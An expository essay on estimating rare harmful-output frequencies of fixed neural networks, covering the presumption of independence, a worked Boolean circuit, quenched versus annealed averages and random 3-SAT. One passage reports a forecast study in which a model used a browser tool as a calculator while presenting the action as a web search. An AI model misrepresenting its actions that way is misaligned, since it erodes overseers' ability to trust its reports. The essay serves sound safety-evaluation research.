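# Frequencies over Inputs and Probabilities about a Neural Network's Internal Structure

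## Two things called probability when a network is fixed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Once training has fixed the weights, the network turns each input into an output through the same series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. People who work on the safety of neural networks often want to know how frequently a trained network will do something harmful, and they state the answer as a probability. "Probability" here can mean the share of inputs that lead to the harmful output, which is a fact about the network and its inputs. It can also mean a judgement about how the network works inside, which someone makes because the share is too hard to calculate.

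The sentence "the chance of a catastrophic output is one in 10¹⁸, because three internal conditions are independent" uses both meanings of probability. The Alignment Research Center's post *Competing with sampling* gives the example behind these numbers. An output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million, so multiplying gives 10⁻¹⁸. "One in 10¹⁸" is a share of inputs. "Because three internal conditions are independent" is a reason for believing that figure. It could mean that somebody has established something about the network, or only that nobody has noticed a connection between the conditions, and the wording doesn't show which.

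### A definite number from a deterministic network

Some notation keeps the two meanings apart. M is a fixed network, meaning one whose weights no longer change, so that each input x gives one output M(x). D is the input distribution, a stated rule that gives every possible input a probability. C is a function that returns 1 if an output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise; when the property is catastrophe, C is a catastrophe detector. The output frequency is then

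p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up the problem this way for an imagined engineering assistant. Here x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C flags actions that would cause large-scale harm.

Nothing in M is random. A given x yields 1 or 0, and yields the same again tomorrow. All the probability comes from D, and p is the total weight that D puts on the inputs that yield 1:

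p = Σ D(x), summed over every x with C(M(x)) = 1.

(For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) Once M, D and C are fixed, this expression has one value, whether or not anyone has computed it, much as the number of primes below 10³⁰ does.

If a set of inputs is small enough, people can run the network on all of them and count. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school arithmetic problems, generated roughly 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers, and ran language models on all of them. One template is a problem about how much sugar went into a drink with a given ratio of sugar to water. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86% of the failures on that template came from variants in which the water term of the ratio was 1. Counting quickly becomes impractical for larger sets, because ten tokens (words or pieces of words)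 from a vocabulary of 50,000 already make about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts.

Language models in ordinary use seem to break the assumption that one input gives one output, since the same prompt can produce different answers. The network itself computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software then picks one with a random number generator. How much this matters is plain from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, who put 313 harmful requests to several models. With the software always taking the likeliest token ("greedy decoding"), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at random, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. (The 74.0% is not itself an output frequency. A request that leads to harm once in 10,000 draws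 has a 63% chance of showing at least one hit in 10,000.)

We can make M deterministic again by counting the random seed, the number that starts the generator, as part of the input. An input is then a pair of prompt and seed, and D covers both. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also separates the two, fixing the task input and then drawing a seed from a fixed distribution over a finite set. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and vary the seed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use greedy decoding and vary only the prompt. Kim and colleagues vary both. Each group reports a probability of failure, but their figures are not interchangeable, so each report needs to state what varies and what is fixed.

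Anything else that affects the output belongs in the input too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the rate after release was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one, and secondarily to differences in the conversations. In the notation above, the environment is part of x, and the replay did not reproduce it accurately.

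So p is always defined for a network and an input distribution together. In their notation, Williams and colleagues label every simulated rate with both the model that answers and the deployment that supplied the conversations. Eshra and colleagues use a second language model to help generate artificial prompts. Replacing that model changes the prompt distribution and substantially shifts the estimated probabilities. They warn readers not to treat their figures as rates in real use.

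### Frequencies inside the network, and independence

An activation is a number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Each input determines every activation, so drawing x from D and running M produces a random draw of a complete set of activations. The distribution of those sets is the induced distribution. The frequency of any condition on the activations, whether on one of them or on a thousand jointly, is the total weight under D of the inputs for which it holds. If C is a network, one can attach it to the end of M. The catastrophe flag is then the last activation, and p is another frequency in the induced distribution.

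Suppose a network takes a whole number as input and has two activations, A and B. A is 1 when the number is even, and B is 1 when it is a multiple of three. The output has property C when both are 1. Let D be the uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 1 to 12. Then A is 1 with frequency 1/2 and B is 1 with frequency 1/3. Both are 1 only for 6 and 12, so their joint frequency is 1/6. These are all frequencies, and anyone can find them by listing the inputs.

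A and B are independent if their joint frequency equals the product of their separate frequencies, which is true here because 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3. If D is instead uniform over the integers from 1 to 10, A has frequency 0.5 and B has 0.3, but only the number 6 satisfies both, so the joint frequency is 0.1 and the product is 0.15. The activations are no longer independent, although no weight has changed. Whether they are independent depends on both M and D, not on anyone's beliefs.

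Someone who knows the 0.5 and the 0.3 but has not listed the numbers that satisfy both conditions can still hold an opinion about the joint frequency. The default is to multiply the two and guess 0.15. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this rule the presumption of independence and treats it as open to revision whenever a relation between the events comes to light. The guess of 0.15 is wrong, but it may still have been sensible. Once the person notices that only multiples of six satisfy both conditions, they lower the guess to 0.1, although the network and the inputs have not changed.

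That gives three levels:

- the frequencies, including joint frequencies of activations;
- the claim that a joint frequency equals the product of the separate ones, which M and D make true or false;
- how strongly someone who has not calculated the joint frequency should believe that claim, or what value of p they should expect.

Independence belongs to the middle level, and the presumption of independence to the last. The sentence "These activations are presumably independent" combines the two, since "independent" describes the network and "presumably" describes somebody's state of information. Christiano and colleagues use separate symbols, one for the true share of inputs on which a circuit returns 1 and another for the best estimate of that share given the arguments so far.

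Exact independence is rare. With ten equally likely inputs, every frequency is a multiple of 0.1, so the joint frequency cannot be the 0.15 that independence would require. For this reason, Alignment Research Center notes, in a footnote to its three-condition example, that the conditions are independent only up to small random variation, which nobody could predict from the structure of the network and the distribution. This variation is harmless when the frequencies are large but can matter when they are tiny, because a discrepancy of 10⁻⁹ is negligible next to 1/6 but a billion times larger than 10⁻¹⁸.

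If the three conditions in the opening sentence each have a frequency of 10⁻⁶, p can be anywhere from 0 to 10⁻⁶. At the top of that range, the three conditions hold on exactly the same inputs, and catastrophe is a trillion times more frequent than the product, 10⁻¹⁸. That figure follows by arithmetic if independence has been established as a fact about M and D, but if independence is only presumed, it is what someone expects p to be for now. Examining the weights more closely may not settle which numbers are right. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, points out that properties of real prompts such as being untrue and being unkind may well go together, and that correlation lies in the inputs people actually send.

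### Estimating the frequency by drawing inputs

The ordinary way to estimate p needs no view about the inside of the network at all. Draw n inputs independently from D, run M on each, and divide the number of hits by n. Each draw is a hit with probability p and so has variance p(1−p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, which gives the estimate a standard error of

√(p(1−p)/n).

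The formula holds for any network, which is the great strength of sampling. Sampling is weaker when p is small, because the standard error as a fraction of p is then about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 expected hits. Kim and colleagues give the example of a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, where reducing the standard error to 10⁻⁶ would require about 10⁷ runs of the model.

When p is far below 1/n, a sample of n draws will probably contain no hits, since the chance of that is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. The essay *Low Probability Estimation* imagines a budget of 10,000 runs. With that budget, the chance of seeing no hits is 90% if p is one in 100,000 and nearly 100% if p is one in a trillion. Seeing no hits makes values of p much above 3/n implausible, but it gives almost no information about where p lies below that.

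Laboratories run into this limit. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. When Williams and colleagues find no cases in a category, they enter the rate as (0 + ½)/(N + 1), where N is the number of turns checked, so that they can still calculate ratios. This rate depends only on N, and for 100,000 turns it is about 0.5 per 100,000.

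Always guessing zero gives an error of exactly p, while the typical error from sampling is about √(p/n). Guessing zero is therefore more accurate than sampling when p is below 1/n, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out about its own sampling baseline.

Better sampling lowers the limit. Kim and colleagues estimate which inputs tend to cause failures, draw those more often, and correct for the bias afterwards. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. But the method relies on failures it has already found, so when a batch contains none, the algorithm keeps the same sampling rule and draws another batch.

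*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the term "low probability estimation" for the remaining problem of finding p when it is too small to estimate by random sampling. Exact calculation is not a general solution, because even estimating such frequencies accurately is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The remaining option is to use the structure of the particular network, which can work. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculated approximate activation distributions from the weights of wide, untrained networks with random weights. Using computation comparable to 5,695 samples, they kept the relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times below the 1/n threshold.

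For the three-condition example, the Alignment Research Center estimates that direct sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ draws, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying takes about 3 × 10⁶ draws. That figure is also rough, because a million draws yield only one expected hit per condition. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent, which the draws barely test. Three million draws would probably reveal conditions that always hold together, since they would produce about three joint hits, but they could not distinguish a joint frequency of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻¹⁸.

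## Assuming independence inside a small circuit

Christiano and colleagues use a circuit with three inputs to show how the presumption of independence works as a calculation rule and where it fails. The circuit is small enough that anybody can check a product of frequencies by counting.

A Boolean circuit is a sequence of gates, each of which takes two values that are 0 or 1 and returns a third. An AND gate returns 1 when both values are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. The circuit is a very small fixed network whose activations are the values of its gates. The input z consists of three bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and D makes all eight settings equally likely. This circuit behaves as Christiano and colleagues report of theirs:

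- X = XOR(z₁, z₃)
- A = OR(z₁, z₂) AND X
- B = OR(z₂, z₃) AND X
- C(z) = XOR(A, B)

C now stands for the whole circuit instead of a catastrophe detector. P(C) is the share of the eight inputs on which the circuit returns 1.

### Six gates and one bad multiplication

The simplest way to estimate P(C) without running the circuit is to go through the gates in order and treat the two values entering each gate as independent. If those values are 1 with estimated frequencies p and q, the gate's own frequency is

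- pq for AND,
- 1 − (1−p)(1−q) for OR,
- p(1−q) + q(1−p) for XOR.

Each input bit starts with probability 1/2. The two OR gates then get 3/4 and X gets 1/2. A and B each get 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the output gets 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

In electrical engineering, *Analysis of Logic Circuits with Faults Using Input Signal Probabilities* (Parker and McCluskey, 1975) gave algorithms for calculating the probability that a logic circuit outputs 1, based on the notion of independent signals. One pass through the gates takes a few operations per gate, which is much faster than checking every input, since the number of inputs doubles with each added bit.

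With only eight inputs, we can list them all:

| z₁ z₂ z₃ | OR(z₁, z₂) | OR(z₂, z₃) | X | A | B | C(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

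The circuit returns 1 on two inputs out of eight, so P(C) is 2/8, a little over half the estimate.

The values for five of the six gates came out exactly right. The OR gates and X each take two separate input bits, which are independent under D. The 3/8 for A is more surprising, because OR(z₁, z₂) and X both depend on z₁. But of these two, only X depends on z₃, and for either value of z₁, X is 1 for one value of z₃ and 0 for the other. X is therefore independent of the pair (z₁, z₂), and so of OR(z₁, z₂). The same argument works for B, with z₁ and z₃ swapped.

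The independence assumption fails only at the last gate. A and B can be 1 only when X is 1, so both are 0 on the four inputs where X is 0. Both are 1 on two of the eight inputs, 011 and 110, so their joint frequency is 16/64, whereas multiplying their separate frequencies gives 9/64.

A shared input is a reason to look for dependence, but it doesn't guarantee it. When a line branches and the branches meet again at a later gate, circuit engineers call the pattern reconvergent fan-out. One remedy is to cut the branching lines. Markowsky (1987) proved in *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits* that an earlier cutting algorithm eventually removes every such pattern, leaving a circuit that can be used to estimate the probabilities in the original.

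### What the product leaves out

For any two activations that are 0 or 1,

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The covariance is defined as the joint frequency minus the product of the individual frequencies, so the formula is always true but only helps once the covariance is known. For the two AND gates, the covariance is 16/64 − 9/64 = 7/64. The presumption of independence sets it to 0, which makes the estimate of P(A and B) too low by 7/64. Since the frequency of XOR(A, B) is P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B), its estimate is too high by twice that amount, 14/64, giving 30/64 instead of 16/64.

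The formula also covers activations that can be any number, with means in place of frequencies. The mean of a product is then the product of the means plus the covariance. Suppose a network squares an input z that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the means gives 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean of z² is 1, because the covariance of z with itself is its variance.

Tracking the covariance of every pair would fix both examples, but it isn't enough in general. Take z₁, z₃ and X from the circuit. Each is 1 on half the inputs, and every pair is independent. The three are never all 1, since X is 0 whenever z₁ and z₃ are both 1, yet multiplying their frequencies gives 1/8. Christiano and colleagues consider the largest obstacle to making heuristic arguments as precise as proofs to be how to extend the presumption of independence coherently, for example from known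 pairs to an unknown triple. Wu and colleagues track such higher-order terms through wide random networks.

Someone who refuses to assume anything about the covariance can still bound the joint frequency:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Two conditions can't hold together more often than the rarer one holds. If their frequencies add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess. For the AND gates, the overlap is between 0 and 3/8, so the output's frequency can be anywhere from 0 to 3/4. This range relies on knowing the 3/8 exactly. If we apply the bounds at every gate without using the independence of the input bits, they rule out no frequency for the output between 0 and 1.

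The bounds are valid but useless here. Getting a single number requires assuming a value for the covariance, and zero is the natural choice when there is no reason to guess a positive value over a negative one.

The covariance of A and B is positive, but a covariance can just as easily be negative. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example with five bits and three conditions, each of which fails on 1/8 of the 32 settings. If the conditions were independent, all three would hold with frequency (7/8)³, about 0.67. But for any two conditions, some bit must be 0 for one to fail and 1 for the other to fail, so no two fail together. The true frequency is therefore 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. This error is small and the one above is large, but we can't tell that from the multiplication alone.

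### Revising the estimate

Suppose someone has calculated 30/64 and then notices that X feeds both AND gates. Christiano and colleagues quote a rule for this situation from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao: when events are obviously correlated and we suspect no further correlation, we should treat them as independent *given* whatever causes the obvious correlation.

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a critic who was partly persuaded by the approach, gives an example from arithmetic. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so independence would imply that 1/24 are divisible by both. The actual share is 1/12, because numbers divisible by 4 or by 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and multiplying these correctly gives 1/6 for both. Since half of all numbers are even, the overall share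 is 1/12. The essay adds that proving this conditional independence amounts to proving that "divisible by 4 and by 6" means "divisible by 12". Someone who only assumes the independence gets the right share without proving it.

In the circuit, X is 1 on half the inputs. On that half, A and B are each 1 with frequency 3/4. If we treat them as independent there, exactly one of them is 1 with frequency 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Halving that gives an estimate of 12/64 over all inputs, which is much closer to the true 16/64 than the earlier estimate of 30/64.

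Next, the person notices that z₂ feeds both OR gates. If z₂ is 1, both OR gates return 1, so A equals B and the output is 0. If z₂ is 0, the OR gates pass on z₁ and z₃. Given X = 1, z₁ and z₃ each equal 1 in half of cases, and if we treat them as independent, they differ in half of cases. The new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/64, which is a worse estimate than 12/64.

The estimate still leaves out the fact that X = 1 exactly when z₁ and z₃ differ. So when X is 1 and z₂ is 0, the output must be 1. With this fact included, the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 16/64, which is exact.

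The successive estimates were 30/64, 12/64, 8/64 and 16/64, while P(C) was 16/64 throughout. Every observation was true and relevant, but one moved the estimate from 12/64 to 8/64, further from P(C). Christiano and colleagues expect this of any estimator, however good. They give the example of a sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, where the sensible first estimate is 0. A proof that one number is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the sum is −1 and the new estimate is worse. Someone can exploit this deliberately by choosing which true facts to point out. We should therefore trust such an estimate only as far as we trust the search for relations behind it and whoever did the searching.

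In a larger circuit, we can't check the independence assumption against a full table of inputs. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, scrambles its input into 256 output bits. If we treat the inputs to every operation as independent, nearly every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the estimated probability that a given input yields 256 zeros is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues write that an argument for raising this estimate to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. The assumption has some support here beyond no one having noticed a relation, since cryptographers work hard to find functions without exploitable structure and others work hard to find structure in them.

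### The same function computed twice

Structureless functions can still produce very strong dependence if a network uses one of them more than once. The Alignment Research Center credits Thomas Read with the following example. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. The network has two layers:

- the first takes x and passes on the pair (x, y), where y = h(x);
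- the second takes (x, y), computes h(x) again, and returns 1 if the result equals y.

The network returns 1 on every input, because h(x) equals h(x). Its output frequency is 1 under any input distribution whatever.

Suppose someone estimates that frequency one layer at a time, replacing the true distribution of activations after each layer with a simpler description. After the first layer, the relation between x and y is too complicated for the description to capture, so it includes only that x follows D and that y is a fair coin flip independent of x. At the second layer, h(x) looks like another fair coin flip. Two independent fair coin flips agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

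The two copies of h(x) are each 1 half the time, and both are 1 with frequency 1/2, the highest joint frequency the bounds allow. Multiplying their separate frequencies gives 1/4. Their covariance is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, but the layer-by-layer description sets it to zero.

We can correct the estimate without understanding h, just by noticing that both layers perform the same computation and modeling h(x) as one coin flip instead of two. We still don't know how the coin lands for a given x, but both layers get the same result, so the estimate rises from 0.5 to the true frequency, 1.

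If the second layer had computed an unrelated scrambled function g, the layer-by-layer estimate of 0.5 would have been about right. Someone who hasn't yet compared the two layers has the same reason to estimate 0.5 whether the second layer computes g or h. A second copy of h written as a different series of operations would make the estimate just as wrong and would be much harder to notice.

The Alignment Research Center says the problem is that modelling each layer separately discards information about *how* the network computed an activation. Each layer adds an approximation error, and the method implicitly assumes that the errors in different layers are unrelated. But the errors can be related when two layers handle the same information in similar ways. The Center concludes that an estimator should model all the activations together.

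### One unknown input, or all of them

The gate-by-gate calculation began by giving each input bit a probability of 1/2. For the first bit, this can mean either that half of the eight inputs have z₁ = 1 or that there is a single input whose first bit is unknown. Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote that their estimators usually treat the bits as unknown values rather than summing over all possible inputs. Strictly speaking, such an estimator estimates C(z), the output on one unknown z specified to be uniformly distributed, and not the frequency P(C). They call the two perspectives essentially equivalent because expectation is linear.

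Linearity means that the estimate of an average is the average of the estimates. P(C) is an average of eight definite numbers:

P(C) = (1/8) × [C(0,0,0) + C(0,0,1) + … + C(1,1,1)].

A linear estimator's value for P(C) is therefore the average of its values for the eight outputs. For an unknown z, C(z) is one of these eight outputs, each with probability 1/8, so its estimate is the same average. The two estimates must agree as long as the estimator uses the same information for both. Running the circuit on all eight inputs gives new information that moves both estimates to 1/4.

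The estimates of C(z) and P(C) are still estimates of different things. C(z) is either 0 or 1, while P(C) is exactly 1/4. Someone who has seen the table estimates C(z) at 1/4 because they don't know which input z is, but they know P(C) exactly. Someone who hasn't seen the table and estimates C(z) at 30/64 is uncertain about both the input and the circuit.

New information can also make the estimates of P(C) and C(z) differ. Suppose the estimate for each of the eight outputs is 30/64, and someone then runs the circuit on (1, 1, 0) and gets 0. One of the eight terms drops from 30/64 to 0, so the estimate of P(C) falls to 7/8 × 30/64, about 0.41. If that person also learns that z is (1, 1, 0), the estimate of C(z) drops to 0, while the estimate of P(C) stays at 0.41.

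The numbers also differ for any question that isn't linear in P(C), such as how likely several draws are to all return 1. Suppose one person has counted and knows that P(C) is 1/4, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2. Both give a single random input a probability of 1/4 of returning 1. For two inputs drawn independently, the first person puts the probability that both return 1 at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, while the second puts it at half of 1/2 × 1/2, which is 1/8. If the first draw returns 1, the first person still gives the next draw a probability of 1/4 of returning 1, but the second now gives it 1/2.

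## Averaging over inputs and averaging over networks

The second person's opinion, that the frequency is 0 or 1/2 with equal chances, is the right one to hold about a certain very small network before reading its weights. The network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and multiplies by another weight w₂:

M(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

Suppose w₁, w₂ and x are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If w₂ is positive, the output is positive whenever w₁x is positive, which happens for half of all inputs. If w₂ is negative, the output is never positive. Each case covers half of the networks, so the average frequency of positive outputs over the networks is 1/4, although no single network has that frequency.

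The same is true of the mean output. For given weights it is w₂|w₁|/√(2π), so a network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 has a mean output of about 2.4. Averaged over all networks, it is 0, because w₂ is as likely to be negative as positive.

### Quenched and annealed

Physicists met this problem in spin glasses, which they model as many tiny magnets, or spins, with random couplings between them. In any one piece of material, the couplings stay constant over the time in which the spins fluctuate. Castellani and Cavagna call such randomness "quenched" in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*. If the couplings changed as fast as the spins, the right calculation would average over both together. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) trace the name "annealed average" to that case in *Statistical physics of inference*.

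For a neural network, the weights θ correspond to the couplings and the inputs to the spins:

- the quenched average is E_x[M_θ(x)], over random inputs, for one given θ;
- the annealed average is E_θ E_x[M_θ(x)], over random weights as well.

An output frequency, as defined at the start, is a quenched average. Wu and colleagues use the term in this sense and warn readers not to confuse averages over inputs with averages over networks, which is easy to do because their networks are random too. They draw a network's weights at random, estimate that network's mean output, and compare the estimate with the true mean. They then average the squared error over networks.

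The annealed mean would have needed no algorithm, because the last layer's weights have mean 0 and are independent of everything before them, so the output averages 0 over networks for every input. In some classes even the quenched mean is trivial. A tanh network without biases (constants added at each layer) gives opposite outputs for x and −x, so its mean output is 0 over inputs that are symmetric around 0. Wu and colleagues therefore added biases to their tanh networks.

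The order of averaging over inputs and weights doesn't matter unless a nonlinear step comes between the two averages. In physics, quenched and annealed averages usually differ in when they take a logarithm. Physicists want the typical value of log Z, where Z is a sum over all configurations of the spins. A quenched calculation averages log Z over samples of material, while an annealed one averages Z and then takes the logarithm, which is much easier but often wrong.

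Zdeborová and Krzakala show why with an example in which Z takes only two values. With their temperature parameter set to 1, Z is e⁻ᴺ in one sample out of N and e⁻²ᴺ in the rest. For N = 100, the one sample with the larger value contributes almost all of the average, which is more than 10⁴¹ times the value of Z in the other 99 samples.

In *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, Winer and Hanin (2025) fix a network's random weights and average an exponential of its output over random inputs, so inputs with extreme outputs dominate the average. They report that averaging this quantity over networks and then taking the logarithm gives a result "not even close" to taking the logarithm for each network and then averaging.

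### Random networks with the input held fixed

Most theory of random networks fixes the inputs and randomises the weights. Its best-known result concerns very wide networks. If we fix two inputs x and x′ and redraw all the weights many times, each output is a sum of many small contributions from the units of the last hidden layer, so the central limit theorem suggests that the two outputs will be jointly normal, with a covariance that depends on x and x′. A random function whose outputs are jointly normal at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends this argument from one hidden layer to many, and Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves the result for fully connected networks of fixed depth as the hidden layers widen.

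The normal distribution here describes how outputs vary across draws of the weights. It doesn't imply that one network's outputs are normally distributed across inputs. Winer and Hanin list two uses for such results: choosing initial weights and learning rates that keep working as networks grow, and describing how Bayesian learning would update a distribution over networks. Neither use requires the output frequency of a particular network. Wu and colleagues do need that frequency because their algorithms take one network's weights as input, so they call the distinction critical.

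Results about random weights can still show how far a class average is to be trusted for a single member. Write p_θ for the output frequency of the network with weights θ, and let C again flag outputs with the property of interest. Then

Var_θ(p_θ) = the average, over independent inputs x and x′, of Cov_θ(C(M_θ(x)), C(M_θ(x′))).

The covariance on the right is taken over random draws of the weights. If it is near zero for almost all pairs of inputs, almost all networks have nearly the same output frequency, and the class average is a good estimate for each of them. If it stays large, the output frequency differs from network to network.

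Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, works out a case where the share of +1 outputs varies widely between networks. The networks are wide and deep, every unit returns +1 or −1, and all weights and biases are random. By symmetry, any given input yields +1 in half of the networks, so the average share across the class is 1/2. When the biases have the same variance as the weighted sums they are added to, Jonasson's formula gives a correlation of about 0.58, across networks, between the outputs on two different inputs. If D spreads its probability over enough inputs, the share then has a standard deviation of about 0.38. The largest possible is 0.5, which would require each network to give a single answer to all inputs. So a typical network in this class heavily favours one answer, and few have a share near 1/2.

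Within one such network, the outputs on an input and a perturbed copy are nearly uncorrelated, under a mild condition on how the copies arise. The correlation of 0.58 appears only when we pool the networks, and it comes entirely from their different mean outputs. We saw the same effect at the end of the last section, where a first draw of 1 made a second more likely for the person who didn't know the frequency. The effect disappears if the networks have no biases, because flipping every bit of the input then flips the output. Each network therefore returns +1 on exactly half of all bit strings, so the class average is right for every member.

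### An average over formulas

In a logical formula the same quantities are easy to count. The five-bit example in the last section, with three conditions that each fail on 1/8 of the settings, is the following formula from the Alignment Research Center:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each bracket is a clause, and a setting of the variables to true or false is an assignment. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses of such a formula. Here the formula corresponds to the network's weights and the assignment to its input, so the output frequency is the share of assignments that satisfy every clause. That share is 20/32 = 0.625, while multiplying the clause frequencies gives (7/8)³ = 343/512, or about 0.670.

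343/512 is the exact average frequency over formulas, although no single formula with five variables can have that frequency, because it is not a multiple of 1/32. If we keep the three variables in each clause and toss a fair coin for each of the nine places to decide whether to write "not" there, we get 512 equally likely formulas. Under any given assignment, exactly one of the eight possible patterns of "not" in a clause makes all three parts false, so the clause holds with probability 7/8. Different clauses use different coins, so all three hold with probability (7/8)³ = 343/512. This is true of each of the 32 assignments, so the average frequency over the 512 formulas is also (7/8)³.

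Counting the satisfying assignments of all 512 formulas confirms it:

| Satisfying assignments, out of 32 | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96 |
| 21 | 192 |
| 22 | 128 |
| 23 | 96 |

The mean is 21.4375, and 21.4375/32 = 343/512. The Center's formula is among the 96 with the fewest satisfying assignments, because no two of its clauses fail on the same assignment.

The argument works for any number C of clauses, even if clauses have variables in common, provided each clause has three distinct variables. The average fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause is (7/8)ᶜ, so with n variables the average number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᶜ. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) gives a more general formula for clauses of any length.

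The expression (7/8)ᶜ can be an estimate for a particular formula or an average over formulas. The estimate relies on the presumption of independence, so it should change if someone finds a relation between the formula's clauses. The average doesn't change with discoveries about one formula, because its independence is a fact about the coin tosses. According to the Alignment Research Center, the class average is a reasonable estimate for a particular formula if that formula was drawn at random.

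### A hundred million solutions on average, and usually none

In the five-variable class, the average is close to every member's value, with a standard deviation of about one assignment in 32. For larger formulas, the average can be far from the value of most members. For example, when formulas have 200 variables and 900 clauses, with the variables in each clause and their signs chosen at random, the average number of satisfying assignments is 2²⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁸, but most of the formulas have none.

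This depends on the number of clauses per variable, which is 4.5 here. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that at 4.268 clauses per variable the probability that a random formula is satisfiable tends to zero as the number of variables grows. Adding clauses can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so the result also holds at 4.5. *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method* gives a threshold of about 4.267, using a method from spin-glass theory that nobody has made rigorous for clauses of three variables. If that value is right, Vorobyev's bound is almost as low as it could be.

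Vorobyev's theorem concerns the limit, and 200 variables is not the limit. For formulas of that size there are simulations by Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, who ran a solver on four million random formulas at each density. With 200 variables, half the formulas were already unsatisfiable at 4.266 clauses per variable, or about 853 clauses. At 900 clauses the unsatisfiable ones must be a majority. If the satisfiable share keeps falling along a normal curve with the slope they measured, only about one formula in twenty still has a solution. (Lundow and Markström suspect that the limiting threshold is slightly below the physicists' figure, at 4.262 or less, which makes no difference at 4.5.)

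The average number of solutions, 2ⁿ(7/8)ᶜ, gives a much higher threshold. It equals 1 when C/n = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Between 4.27 and 5.19 clauses per variable, the average number of solutions grows exponentially with n while the share of formulas with any solution shrinks towards zero.

This is possible because solutions disappear together rather than one at a time. Monasson and Zecchina, in *The Entropy of the K-Satisfiability Problem*, estimated that a typical formula at the threshold still has about e^(0.1n) solutions, or around 5 × 10⁸ for 200 variables. A few more clauses then create contradictions that eliminate them all. A formula near the threshold therefore tends to have either an enormous number of solutions or none.

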